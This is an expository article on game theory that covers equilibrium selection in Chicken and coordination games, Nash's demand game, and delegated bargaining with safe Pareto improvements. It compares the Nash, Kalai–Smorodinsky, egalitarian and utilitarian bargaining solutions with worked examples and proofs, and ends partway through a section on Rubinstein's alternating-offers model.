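# Equilibrium selection, incompatible bargaining solutions and safe Pareto improvements

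## Why bargaining games have many equilibria

Equilibrium selection is the problem of settling which of several equilibria of a game the players will play. It matters most in bargaining, where two parties can both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones, and may end up with none if each holds out for its favourite. Economists have formal rules for picking one agreement, called bargaining solutions, but different rules pick different agreements, and more than one rule is defensible. Newer work tries to make this dispute less harmful without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows that parties who bargain through agents can sometimes change the agents' instructions so that every party is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have bargained. The paper calls such a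 change a safe Pareto improvement.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Osborne's textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* (2004) defines a strategic game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the combinations of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent those preferences, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Each player chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. A strategy can be a single action (a pure strategy) or a lottery over actions (a mixed strategy). When outcomes are random, players compare average payoffs.

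The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay quiet or inform on the other. In Osborne's version, both get a payoff of 2 if both stay quiet and 1 if both inform. If only one informs, that suspect gets 3 and the other gets 0. Informing gives a payoff one unit higher than staying quiet whatever the other suspect does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates staying quiet. A player who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to choose a dominated action, so both inform and get 1.

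That result is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash (1951) built his theory of independent players on this idea in *Non-Cooperative Games*. A change that leaves no party worse off is a Pareto improvement, and it is strict if at least one party gains. An outcome that allows no strict improvement is Pareto-efficient. Mutual informing is not efficient, because both suspects could get 2, which they prefer to 1.

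The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case for arranging an agreement. Nearly everyone accepts that the suspects will inform on each other without one, so they can see that a binding promise to stay quiet helps both. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) contrasts this with the game of Chicken, where it is much less clear what would happen without an agreement.

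### Chicken and its three equilibria

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can Dare (keep going) or Swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a version in which player 2 can also Concede. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve | Player 2: Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

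Player 2 gets 0 from Concede in either row and 1 or 3 from Swerve, so Swerve strictly dominates Concede and we can drop that column. The remaining game is ordinary symmetric Chicken, where neither strategy dominates the other because Dare is the better reply to Swerve (5 against 3) and Swerve is the better reply to Dare (1 against −9).

Two of the four remaining cells are equilibria in pure strategies. At (Dare, Swerve), player 1 would fall from 5 to 3 by swerving and player 2 would fall from 1 to −9 by daring, so neither has a reason to switch. The same holds at (Swerve, Dare) with the roles exchanged. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either player could gain 2 by daring at (Swerve, Swerve) or 10 by swerving at (Dare, Dare). Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it dares.

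The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Suppose the other player dares with probability *p*. Daring then gives an average payoff of −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*, and swerving gives *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*. A player will randomise only if the two are equal, which requires *p* = 1/6. When both players dare with probability 1/6, they collide with probability 1/36 and each gets 3 − 2/6 = 8/3 on average. Both would do better by swerving together, which gives each of them 3, so this equilibrium is inefficient. The three outcomes without a collision are all efficient, because the payoffs in each add up to 6, the highest total in the reduced game.

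Even with only two actions per player, the game therefore has three equilibria, worth (5, 1), (1, 5) and (8/3, 8/3). The definition of equilibrium rules out other strategy pairs but doesn't determine which of these three will be played. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which someone must decide whether two friends, Alice and Bob, will play Chicken tomorrow or receive \$5 each. The answer can depend on which equilibrium of Chicken they would have reached. In the units of the table above, a sure 4 each is better for both players than the mixed equilibrium, but it is one unit less than player 1 would get by daring successfully. The paper calls equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

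### Coordination with and without a conflict of interest

Having several equilibria does not by itself create a dispute. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares three small games in which two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert and get nothing if they choose differently.

| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
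|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a pure coordination game, the players may fail to meet, but neither cares which concert they attend, so a single message from either of them would settle it. In both versions of Bach or Stravinsky, the players agree that meeting is better than not meeting but disagree about where to meet, and this combination makes the game a bargaining problem. In general, a bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible payoff pairs and a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement, where the parties prefer different efficient outcomes.

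### Nash's demand game

Bargaining games can have far more than two or three equilibria, as the demand game in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) shows. In this model of negotiation, two players simultaneously and independently name the payoffs they want. If the two demands are jointly feasible, each player receives what it demanded. If they are not, both receive their disagreement payoffs.

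In the capped split, two parties divide 100 units, party 2 can use at most 50 of them, and both get 0 if they disagree. Suppose party 1 demands 70 and party 2 demands 30. If party 1 asks for less, it gets less. If it asks for more, the demands add up to more than 100 and it gets 0. The same is true for party 2, so 70 and 30 form an equilibrium. The same argument works for 55 and 45, for 90 and 10, and even for 100 and 0, where party 2 gets nothing whatever it asks for. Every efficient division, from 50–50 to 100–0, is therefore an equilibrium of the demand game. Without the cap, there would also be a deadlocked equilibrium in which both parties demand all 100, because the only demand compatible with the other's is 0, so neither can gain by giving way alone.

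Nash wrote that the demand game will generally have "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" (quoted in Duman and Trockel 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*). He tried to single one out by "smoothing" the game, so that payoffs fall gradually just beyond the feasible set instead of dropping to nothing at its edge. As the smoothing shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the smoothed games converge to a single division. Duman and Trockel show that this division depends on how one smooths. For every efficient division in which both players gain, they construct a family of smoothed games that selects it in the same way. If the smoothing represents a chance that slightly excessive demands still go through, then in all their families except Nash's the two players must face different chances for the same pair of demands. That may be a reason to prefer Nash's version, but it relies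 on treating the players alike, which the equilibrium concept alone does not require.

### How sensible players end up with nothing

In Osborne's account, equilibrium assumes that each player chooses its best action given what it believes the others will do, and that those beliefs are correct. To justify the second assumption, he imagines players who have played the same game many times against changing opponents and have learned how a typical opponent behaves. A buyer in a market with posted prices might have roughly this kind of experience, but two states negotiating over a particular border, or two firms negotiating over a particular merger, usually do not.

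If the parties have incorrect beliefs about each other's actions, each can play its part of a different equilibrium, so that their actions together don't form one. In the capped split, party 1 might expect an 80–20 division and demand 80, while party 2 expects 60–40 and demands 40. Each demand is the best reply to what that party expected, but they total 120, so both get 0. Demands that are too low, such as 60 and 20, are compatible but leave 20 units unclaimed. In Chicken, two players who each expect to win will both dare and get −9. If each expects to lose, both will swerve and get 3, which happens to be efficient.

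Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the players may fail to reach an agreement even if they can negotiate and sign one before playing. Suppose they consider tossing a coin between (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare), which is worth 3 to each on average and never ends in a collision. If player 1 expects to dare while player 2 swerves, player 1 expects 5 and sees the coin toss as a loss of 2. Player 2 may expect the opposite and object for the same reason. Together they then expect 10, but no outcome of ordinary Chicken yields more than 6 in total, and even the outcomes with Concede yield only 8, so no agreement can satisfy both. Asking the players what they expect doesn't help much either, because claiming to be confident of winning improves a player's bargaining position whether or not the claim is true.

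### Focal points and symmetry

People do coordinate in practice, often without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, solutions that stand out so much that each person expects the other to expect them. A landmark can be a focal point, and so can an option with a distinctive label.

Experiments suggest that labels help players coordinate much less when their interests differ. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that players often coordinated on the salient label when the payoffs were equal. When the payoffs gave the players different favourites, even by a tiny margin, the labels lost much of their effect and miscoordination was common. A plausible reason is that a player with a favourite has to guess whether the other player will follow the label or the payoffs. *Stake size and the power of focal points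 in coordination games* found that larger stakes improved coordination on the salient label when interests coincided. When interests differed, coordination did not vary with the stakes and stayed close to the rate in the mixed equilibrium. In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game above, that rate would be 48 percent, slightly below the 50 percent that the players would achieve by each choosing a concert at random.

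Symmetry in the payoffs is a different kind of clue, and it can help players choose an equilibrium even when they want different things. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, Stastny and colleagues note, the obvious answer is to flip a fair coin that both players can see. This gives each player an average payoff of 2.5, and no other arrangement has a higher total, minimum or product of the two payoffs. The players need a shared coin, though, and both must accept it. Without one, treating the players alike in Chicken leads to the mixed equilibrium, in which they sometimes collide.

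The asymmetric version has no such obvious answer. Meeting at the Bach concert gives the highest total (5), meeting at the Stravinsky concert gives the highest minimum (2), and a fair coin between them gives 3 and 1.5, which is the highest product. A respectable principle supports each of these choices. Such principles can still rule out the worst candidates. In another example from Stastny and colleagues, the two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), and the second has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less. But in asymmetric games, reasonable parties can still disagree about which of the remaining candidates to choose.

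### Handing the game to someone else

A party to a game like this may prefer to let someone else play it. The party is then the principal, and the agent that plays on its behalf is the representative. A representative can be a lawyer, a diplomat or software. Stastny and colleagues, for example, consider companies that separately train negotiating systems and deploy them without consulting each other.

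Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two countries separated by a desert where geologists have just found oil. Each country can send its army to claim the desert or hold back. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they get 1 each. The payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. Each parliament appoints a commission of experts and tells it, in effect, to make whatever demands it thinks best for the country. This instruction is the default, under which the representatives do their best in the original game.

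The parliaments delegate because they trust the commissions' judgement more than their own, and because there is no widely accepted procedure they could write into the instructions instead. But the game still has multiple equilibria however expert the commissions are. Even two brilliant commissions may fail to arrive at the same one, so war remains possible.

This game is symmetric, so one could object that the parliaments should expect its symmetric equilibrium, in which each side sends its army with probability 1/4. War then happens with probability 1/16, and each country gets 0.75 on average. A parliament that trusted this forecast would sign a treaty under which both sides hold back, since each would then get 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and that in many games it is unclear which equilibrium to expect. They assume the principals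 are unable or unwilling to put probabilities on what their representatives would do, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty. A parliament in that condition cannot tell whether the treaty's payoff of 1 is higher or lower than what its commission would have obtained.

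## The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The parliaments in the desert example had no widely accepted procedure to write into their commissions' instructions, although economists have proposed many. The best known are the Nash solution (1950) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (1975). Each is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of four reasonable-looking conditions. The two lists share three conditions and differ in the fourth, so the rules can recommend different agreements in the same negotiation.

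### From a negotiation to a set of payoffs

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) illustrated his theory with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash gave each object a utility for each person. For instance, the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, while the pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they swap just these two objects, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. If they don't trade, both gain 0.

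Every possible trade gives a pair of gains in this way, and these pairs make up the feasible set *S*. The disagreement point *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂) is (0, 0) here.

Nash assumed that *S* is convex, meaning that if two payoff pairs are feasible, so is every pair on the straight line between them. This is justified if the parties can agree on a lottery. For example, one of Bill and Jack's possible trades gives them gains of 12 and 5, and another gives them 6 and 7, so a coin toss between the two gives them average gains of 9 and 6. Nash also assumed that *S* is closed and bounded, so that any continuous measure of how good an agreement is reaches a maximum in *S*.

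Textbook versions add further conditions. *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) leaves out every pair that gives a party less than its disagreement payoff, because that party would refuse and one party's refusal is enough to cause disagreement. It also requires at least one agreement that is better than disagreement for both parties. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) also assumes that parties can throw payoff away, so any pair lying between *d* and a feasible pair is feasible too.

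The model leaves out everything else about the negotiation, including what the parties are dividing and why some payoffs are out of reach. Two negotiations with the same *S* and *d* are the same bargaining problem and must have the same solution. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this feature, and it matters in the capped split below. Nash also idealised the parties as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes.

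### Nash's four axioms

Nash wrote down conditions, or axioms, that a rule for picking one payoff pair in every bargaining problem should meet, and then showed that only one rule meets them all. (Others later derived the same rule from models of offers and counter-offers.)

Efficiency, the least controversial axiom, requires the rule to pick a Pareto-efficient agreement. Nash's version is slightly weaker, since it excludes an agreement only if another is better for both parties. He justified it by arguing that each party wants as much as it can get from the final bargain.

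Symmetry requires the rule to give the parties equal payoffs if swapping their payoffs leaves both *S* and *d* unchanged. Nash interpreted this as expressing equal bargaining skill. Without symmetry, the other axioms would allow some very lopsided rules, such as the dictatorial rule that gives party 1 as much as possible and leaves party 2 at its disagreement payoff. Kıbrıs notes that this rule satisfies every other axiom in this section, except that it can fall slightly short of full efficiency.

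Invariance to rescaling comes from the way economists measure utility. If we multiply one party's payoffs by a positive number, or add a constant to them, the new numbers describe the same preferences, so the agreement should stay the same. Nash built this into his set-up and did not list it as a separate axiom. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European goods. The candidate's payoff is *t*, the Union's is 1 − *t*, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Symmetry and efficiency require a tariff of 1/2. Now suppose someone records the Union's payoff as 2(1 − *t*). The Union's preferences have not changed, so the tariff should still be 1/2, even though the recorded payoffs are now 1/2 for the candidate and 1 for the Union.

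The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* explains that economists usually conclude that a rule with this property makes no comparison between one person's utility and another's. But the property covers only linear changes. A non-linear change can alter a party's attitude to risk without altering its ranking of sure outcomes, and this can change Nash's solution. If the candidate country becomes risk-averse, with payoff √*t* in place of *t*, its Nash tariff drops from 1/2 to 1/3. One might want a rule that ignores attitudes to risk as well. Kıbrıs cites Lloyd Shapley's 1969 proof that the only such rules for two parties are the dictatorial ones and the rule that always picks disagreement.

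Nash's remaining axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the feasible set shrinks but still contains the agreement that the rule picked from the larger set, the rule must pick that agreement again. Nash argued that if two rational people consider an agreement fair when they have many options, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue certain other options. They lose nothing by promising, because they were not going to choose those options anyway. Once they have promised, they face the smaller problem, so its solution must be the same agreement.

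*Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) describes efficiency, symmetry and invariance to rescaling as "exceedingly natural" and essentially unchallenged. This slightly overstates the acceptance of invariance to rescaling, which other well-known rules are designed to violate. Independence has drawn more criticism, and Nash's proof relies on it most.

### The product rule and its proof

Nash's rule picks the feasible pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement:

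(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂)

For Bill and Jack, the product of the gains is largest when Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56. If Jack kept the knife, they would be 6 and 7, for a product of 42.

There is always exactly one such pair. A maximum exists because *S* is closed and bounded. If two different pairs shared the highest product, the pair halfway between them would also be feasible and have a higher product. For example, the gains (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have a product of 4, while their midpoint (2.5, 2.5) has a product of 6.25.

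The product rule satisfies the four axioms. Raising one party's gain without lowering the other's increases the product, so the maximum is efficient. In a symmetric problem, swapping the two parties' gains in the best pair gives another available pair with the same product. Since there is only one best pair, the two gains must be equal. Rescaling a party's payoffs multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't affect which is largest. The largest product also remains the largest when some of the other options are removed.

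Showing that no other rule satisfies them is harder. The proof starts with any rule that satisfies them and any bargaining problem. It follows Nash and Demuynck, with a shortcut in the algebra.

1. Rescale both parties' payoffs so that the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and the pair with the highest product becomes (1, 1). To do this, subtract each party's disagreement payoff and then divide by its gain at the best pair. Since the highest product is now 1 × 1, no pair in the rescaled set has a product above 1.

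2. Show that no pair in the rescaled set adds up to more than 2. Suppose that some pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) did. By convexity, the set would also contain the point a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) to that pair. The product of its coordinates is 1 + ε(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2) + ε²(*x*₁ − 1)(*x*₂ − 1). For small enough ε the middle term outweighs the last one, so the product is above 1, which contradicts step 1. For example, (1.8, 0.4) has a product of only 0.72, but a tenth of the way towards it from (1, 1) lies (1.08, 0.94), whose product is about 1.015.

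3. Consider a different, larger problem, in which the parties can reach any pair of non-negative payoffs that add up to at most 2. This feasible set is a symmetric triangle. By symmetry the parties get equal payoffs, and by efficiency the payoffs add up to 2, so the rule must pick (1, 1).

4. Return to the rescaled problem. By step 2 its feasible set lies inside the triangle, and it contains (1, 1). By independence, the rule must pick (1, 1) here as well.

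5. Undo the rescaling. By invariance, the rule picks the pair with the highest product in the original problem.

The triangle in step 3 includes many agreements that the parties could never make. Symmetry and efficiency determine the solution to this imaginary problem, and independence carries it over to the real one. The Nash solution therefore depends only on the shape of the feasible set near the solution, not on features further away, such as the best result that either party could hope for.

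Kıbrıs explains that if we drop symmetry and keep the other three axioms, we get a family of weighted Nash rules. Each rule maximizes the product of party 1's gain raised to the power *p* and party 2's gain raised to the power 1 − *p*. We can interpret *p* as party 1's share of the bargaining power. The ordinary Nash rule is the case *p* = 1/2.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, argued that Nash's solution can treat a party badly when its opportunities improve. In their example, both parties get 0 if they disagree. The first feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 0). The second contains the first and has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For any positive payoff to party 1, party 2 can get more in the second set than in the first.

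| Party 1 receives | Most that party 2 can get, smaller set | Most that party 2 can get, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The smaller set is symmetric, so its Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). In the larger set, the efficient pairs lie on the line *x*₂ = 1 − 0.3*x*₁, and the product of the payoffs, *x*₁(1 − 0.3*x*₁), increases up to *x*₁ = 1. The Nash solution is therefore (1, 0.7). Party 2's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.70 even though its options have improved. Kalai and Smorodinsky thought party 2 would have good reason to demand more in the larger problem.

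One argument for Nash's answer here is that, in the larger set, party 2 gives up very little when party 1 gets more. Moving from equal payoffs of about 0.77 to (1, 0.7) raises party 1's payoff by 30 percent and lowers party 2's by 9 percent. Under the product rule, a change is an improvement if one party's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Party 2 might reply that it sees no reason to accept a lower payoff so that party 1 can have a higher one.

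Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom. Suppose that party 1's best possible payoff is the same in two problems, and that for every payoff party 1 might receive, party 2 can get at least as much in the second problem as in the first. Then the rule must give party 2 at least as much in the second problem. The same must hold with the parties' roles exchanged. Kıbrıs mentions that Alvin Roth later showed that the result still holds if the axiom is applied only to enlargements of the feasible set that leave both parties' best possible payoffs unchanged.

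### The ideal point and equal proportions

The best payoff that each party could get, if the other received no less than its disagreement payoff, gives the ideal point *e* = (*e*₁, *e*₂). The parties usually can't both have their best payoff, so the ideal point normally lies outside the feasible set. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient pair at which each party receives the same proportion of its greatest possible gain:

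(*x*₁ − *d*₁) / (*e*₁ − *d*₁) = (*x*₂ − *d*₂) / (*e*₂ − *d*₂)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the farthest feasible point along the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. In both problems in the table above, the ideal point is (1, 1), so the line is the diagonal. It leaves the smaller set at (0.75, 0.75) and the larger one where *x* = 1 − 0.3*x*, which gives each party 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Party 2's payoff therefore rises from 0.75 to about 0.77.

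For Bill and Jack, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is close to Nash's. The most that Bill can gain without making Jack worse off is 18, if Jack hands over everything he owns for the book and the whip. The most that Jack can gain without making Bill worse off is 8.5 on average, from a coin toss between a trade that gives Bill 2 and Jack 8 and one that leaves Bill 2 worse off and gives Jack 9. Under the solution, Bill gains 11.2 and Jack gains 5.3, each about 62 percent of his maximum. They can achieve this by making the trade that Nash's rule recommends, but with a probability of about 14 percent that Jack keeps the knife.

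The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance to rescaling and monotonicity. The proof resembles Nash's, but it starts from a smaller problem instead of a larger one. By invariance to rescaling, we can assume that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then has equal coordinates (*k*, *k*). The smaller problem has a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (*k*, *k*) and (0, 1). This set is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the four axioms must pick (*k*, *k*) there. The set also lies inside the original feasible set and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity both parties must get at least *k* in the original problem. Since (*k*, *k*) is efficient in the original problem, neither party can get more than *k* unless the other gets less, so the rule must pick (*k*, *k*).

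The argument uses free disposal, the assumption that players can throw payoff away, to ensure that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible. For problems without free disposal, Demuynck first adds the missing lower payoffs and then checks that this changes neither the ideal point nor the efficient pairs.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates Nash's independence axiom because its solution depends on the ideal point. But if the feasible set shrinks without changing the ideal point or excluding the old solution, the solution stays the same, because the line to the ideal point still leaves the set at the same place. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, used an axiom of this kind, independence of alternatives other than the ideal point, to extend and modify the rule for larger groups. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement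 point monotonicity* (2011) derives the two-party rule from a restricted form of independence and a condition on changes in the disagreement point, without using Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom. Supporters of the two solutions could therefore agree on much of independence, but they disagree about whether the best payoff a party could have hoped for should affect what it gets.

### The capped split

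The capped split isolates this disagreement. Party 2 can use at most 50 of the 100 units. Each party's payoff is the number of units it uses.

Without the cap, the problem is symmetric and both rules give (50, 50). With the cap, the Nash solution is still (50, 50), because an even split maximizes the product *x*₁ × *x*₂ and the cap allows it. The cap moves the ideal point from (100, 100) to (100, 50), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives party 1 twice as much as party 2. Since the two amounts must add up to 100, the solution is about (66.7, 33.3), which gives each party two thirds of the most it could have had.

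How far apart the rules are depends on the size of the cap.

| Most that party 2 can use | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no cap) | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 75 | 50, 50 | 57.1, 42.9 |
| 50 | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 |
| 20 | 80, 20 | 83.3, 16.7 |

The two solutions differ most when the cap is 50. Above 50, the cap has no effect on the Nash solution. Below 50, the Nash solution gives party 2 everything it can use, and the difference between the two solutions shrinks as the cap falls.

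The two solutions differ because of the independence axiom. The cap removes only agreements that would have given party 2 more than half. Neither party was going to insist on those, since (50, 50) was the solution without the cap. Party 2 can therefore complain that it loses 16.7 units under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because agreements nobody would have chosen are no longer available.

Party 1 has an equally large complaint about the Nash rule. In a more restricted problem, the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (100, 0), (66.7, 33.3) and (0, 50). Doubling party 2's payoffs, which invariance allows, makes this problem symmetric, so every rule that satisfies the three shared axioms must pick (66.7, 33.3) in the original units. The capped split has the same ideal point and contains all the agreements of the restricted problem plus others, including (50, 50). Yet the Nash rule gives party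 1 only 50 in the capped split, so party 1 loses 16.7 units because more agreements have become available.

These two comparisons also show that a rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and invariance to rescaling cannot satisfy both independence and monotonicity. Independence requires (50, 50) when we start from the uncapped problem, but monotonicity requires at least 66.7 for party 1 when we start from the restricted problem.

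Which one to give up may depend on details the model leaves out. Suppose the units are litres of water and party 2's tank holds only 50. Party 2 needs those 50 litres as much as it would with a larger tank, and it may find it absurd that the size of the tank should reduce its share. It can add that moving from (66.7, 33.3) to (50, 50) takes away a quarter of party 1's water and increases party 2's by half. Party 1 can also appeal to fairness, answering that an even split fills party 2's tank but gives party 1 only half of what it could use, so party 1 makes the entire concession.

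If both parties accept invariance to rescaling, party 2 cannot defend 50–50 just by saying that it is equal. If we record party 2's payoff as the percentage of its tank that it fills, (50, 50) becomes (50, 100), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes (66.7, 66.7). Under invariance, both scales are equally correct. The Nash solution is 50–50 because that split maximizes the product of the payoffs, and the two payoffs happen to be equal in the original units.

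There are other rules besides these two. Kıbrıs describes an equal-area rule, which picks the efficient agreement at which the set of outcomes that party 1 would prefer has the same area as the set that party 2 would prefer. In the capped split, it gives (62.5, 37.5). A weighted Nash rule that assigns party 1 two thirds of the bargaining power gives (66.7, 33.3), the same division as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Someone who saw the parties settle on this division could not tell whether they had followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or whether party 1 was the stronger bargainer.

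Nalebuff (2019) expects that when two perspectives lead to different outcomes, each side will pick the one that favours it. His example is a negotiation in which his own company and a partner 2,000 times its size had to divide a saving of \$5 million, and he notes that the choice between Nash's axioms and rival sets raises the same problem. In the capped split, party 1 gets 16.7 more under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and so has a reason to favour monotonicity, while party 2 gets 16.7 more under Nash's and has a reason to favour independence. Even sincere parties could reach opposite conclusions, since neither axiom is unreasonable.

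The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide in some asymmetric problems. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, for example, the fair coin toss is the Nash solution, because it has the highest product of payoffs, and it is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### Equal gains and the largest total

Two simpler rules do require comparing the parties' utilities. The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. The utilitarian rule picks the agreement with the highest total payoff.

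The egalitarian and utilitarian rules therefore both depend on the units. In the tariff example with payoffs *t* and 1 − *t*, the egalitarian tariff is 1/2. If we record the Union's payoff as 2(1 − *t*), the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3, because the rule counts the doubled numbers as a real benefit to the Union and raises the candidate's payoff to match. The same change shifts the utilitarian result in the Union's favor. With the original payoffs, every tariff gives a total of 1, so all tariffs tie. With the doubled payoffs, the total is 2 − *t*, so the rule picks a tariff of 0, which gives the Union everything. A supporter of either rule would say that the units should be meaningful and that the parties must first agree on how to compare their benefits, but in many negotiations they would argue about that comparison too.

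The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point. For Bill and Jack, the highest total gain is 18. The trade that gives them 14 and 4 achieves it, but so does trading everything Jack owns for the book, which leaves Bill with a gain of 20 and Jack with a loss of 2. Kıbrıs suggests restricting the rule to agreements that both parties prefer to disagreement. The egalitarian rule gives Bill and Jack 6.75 each.

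In the capped split, the egalitarian solution is (50, 50), the same as Nash's, while the utilitarian rule does not single out one efficient division because they all add up to 100. If party 2 could use only 20 units, the egalitarian rule would give each party 20, the largest equal gain, and waste the other 60, even though party 1 could use them without making party 2 worse off. The rule is efficient only in Nash's weaker sense that no other agreement would be better for both parties.

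The table shows which rules satisfy which axioms in two-party problems. The utilitarian column assumes that a single agreement has the highest total.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Weaker form only | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance to rescaling | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
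| Monotonicity when the ideal point stays fixed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity under any enlargement | No | No | Yes | No |

The condition in the bottom row is stronger than Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom. It requires that no party loses when the feasible set grows, even if the ideal point changes. According to Kıbrıs, Kalai showed in 1977 that the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with symmetry, the weaker form of efficiency and invariance to adding constants to the payoffs.

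In their comparison of the four rules, Stastny and colleagues credit both the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and a fully efficient version of the egalitarian rule with resource monotonicity, which they define as requiring that raising the payoffs of any outcome make no agent worse off. The capped split provides counterexamples for both rules. If party 2's cap rises from 50 to 60, some outcomes become better for party 2 and none becomes worse for anyone, but party 1's Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff falls from 66.7 to 62.5. Under the fully efficient egalitarian rule, raising the cap from 20 to 50 changes the payoffs from (80, 20) to (50, 50), so party 1 loses 30 units.

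## Whether theory or evidence singles out one solution

Each party to the capped split can use the axioms to make a respectable case, but not to settle the disagreement. Capable agents might still all arrive at the same solution if something besides the axioms pointed to it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, suggests that a model of the negotiation itself can be evidence about which solution real bargaining would produce. Nash hoped that such models and the axioms would support each other. According to Kıbrıs, economists now use "Nash program" to mean the search for negotiation games whose equilibria match a given bargaining solution.

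### Alternating offers

The best-known of these games comes from Rubinstein (1982). Two players take turns proposing a division. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or rejects and makes the next proposal. Each extra round multiplies the value of an agreement by a factor δ, which is less than 1 either because the players are impatient or because each rejection carries a risk that the talks collapse and both get nothing. If the talks collapse after 10 percent of rejections, δ is 0.9.

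Osborne (2018) shows in his *ECO2030* lecture on bargaining that with one round, the proposer would take everything, because the responder gets nothing by refusing. With more rounds, the responder can refuse and become the proposer, so the first offer must be worth as much as waiting. Suppose the players divide 100 units without a cap and a proposer can always keep *x*. The responder expects δ*x* from waiting, so 100 − *x* = δ*x* and *x* = 100/(1 + δ). The proposer keeps 52.6 units if δ is 0.9 and 50.3 if δ is 0.99.

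Rubinstein proved that the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is still their best choice after any sequence of offers, which rules out empty threats such as a vow never to accept less than 90 units. Having a single equilibrium also avoids the problem with Nash's demand game, where every efficient division is an equilibrium.

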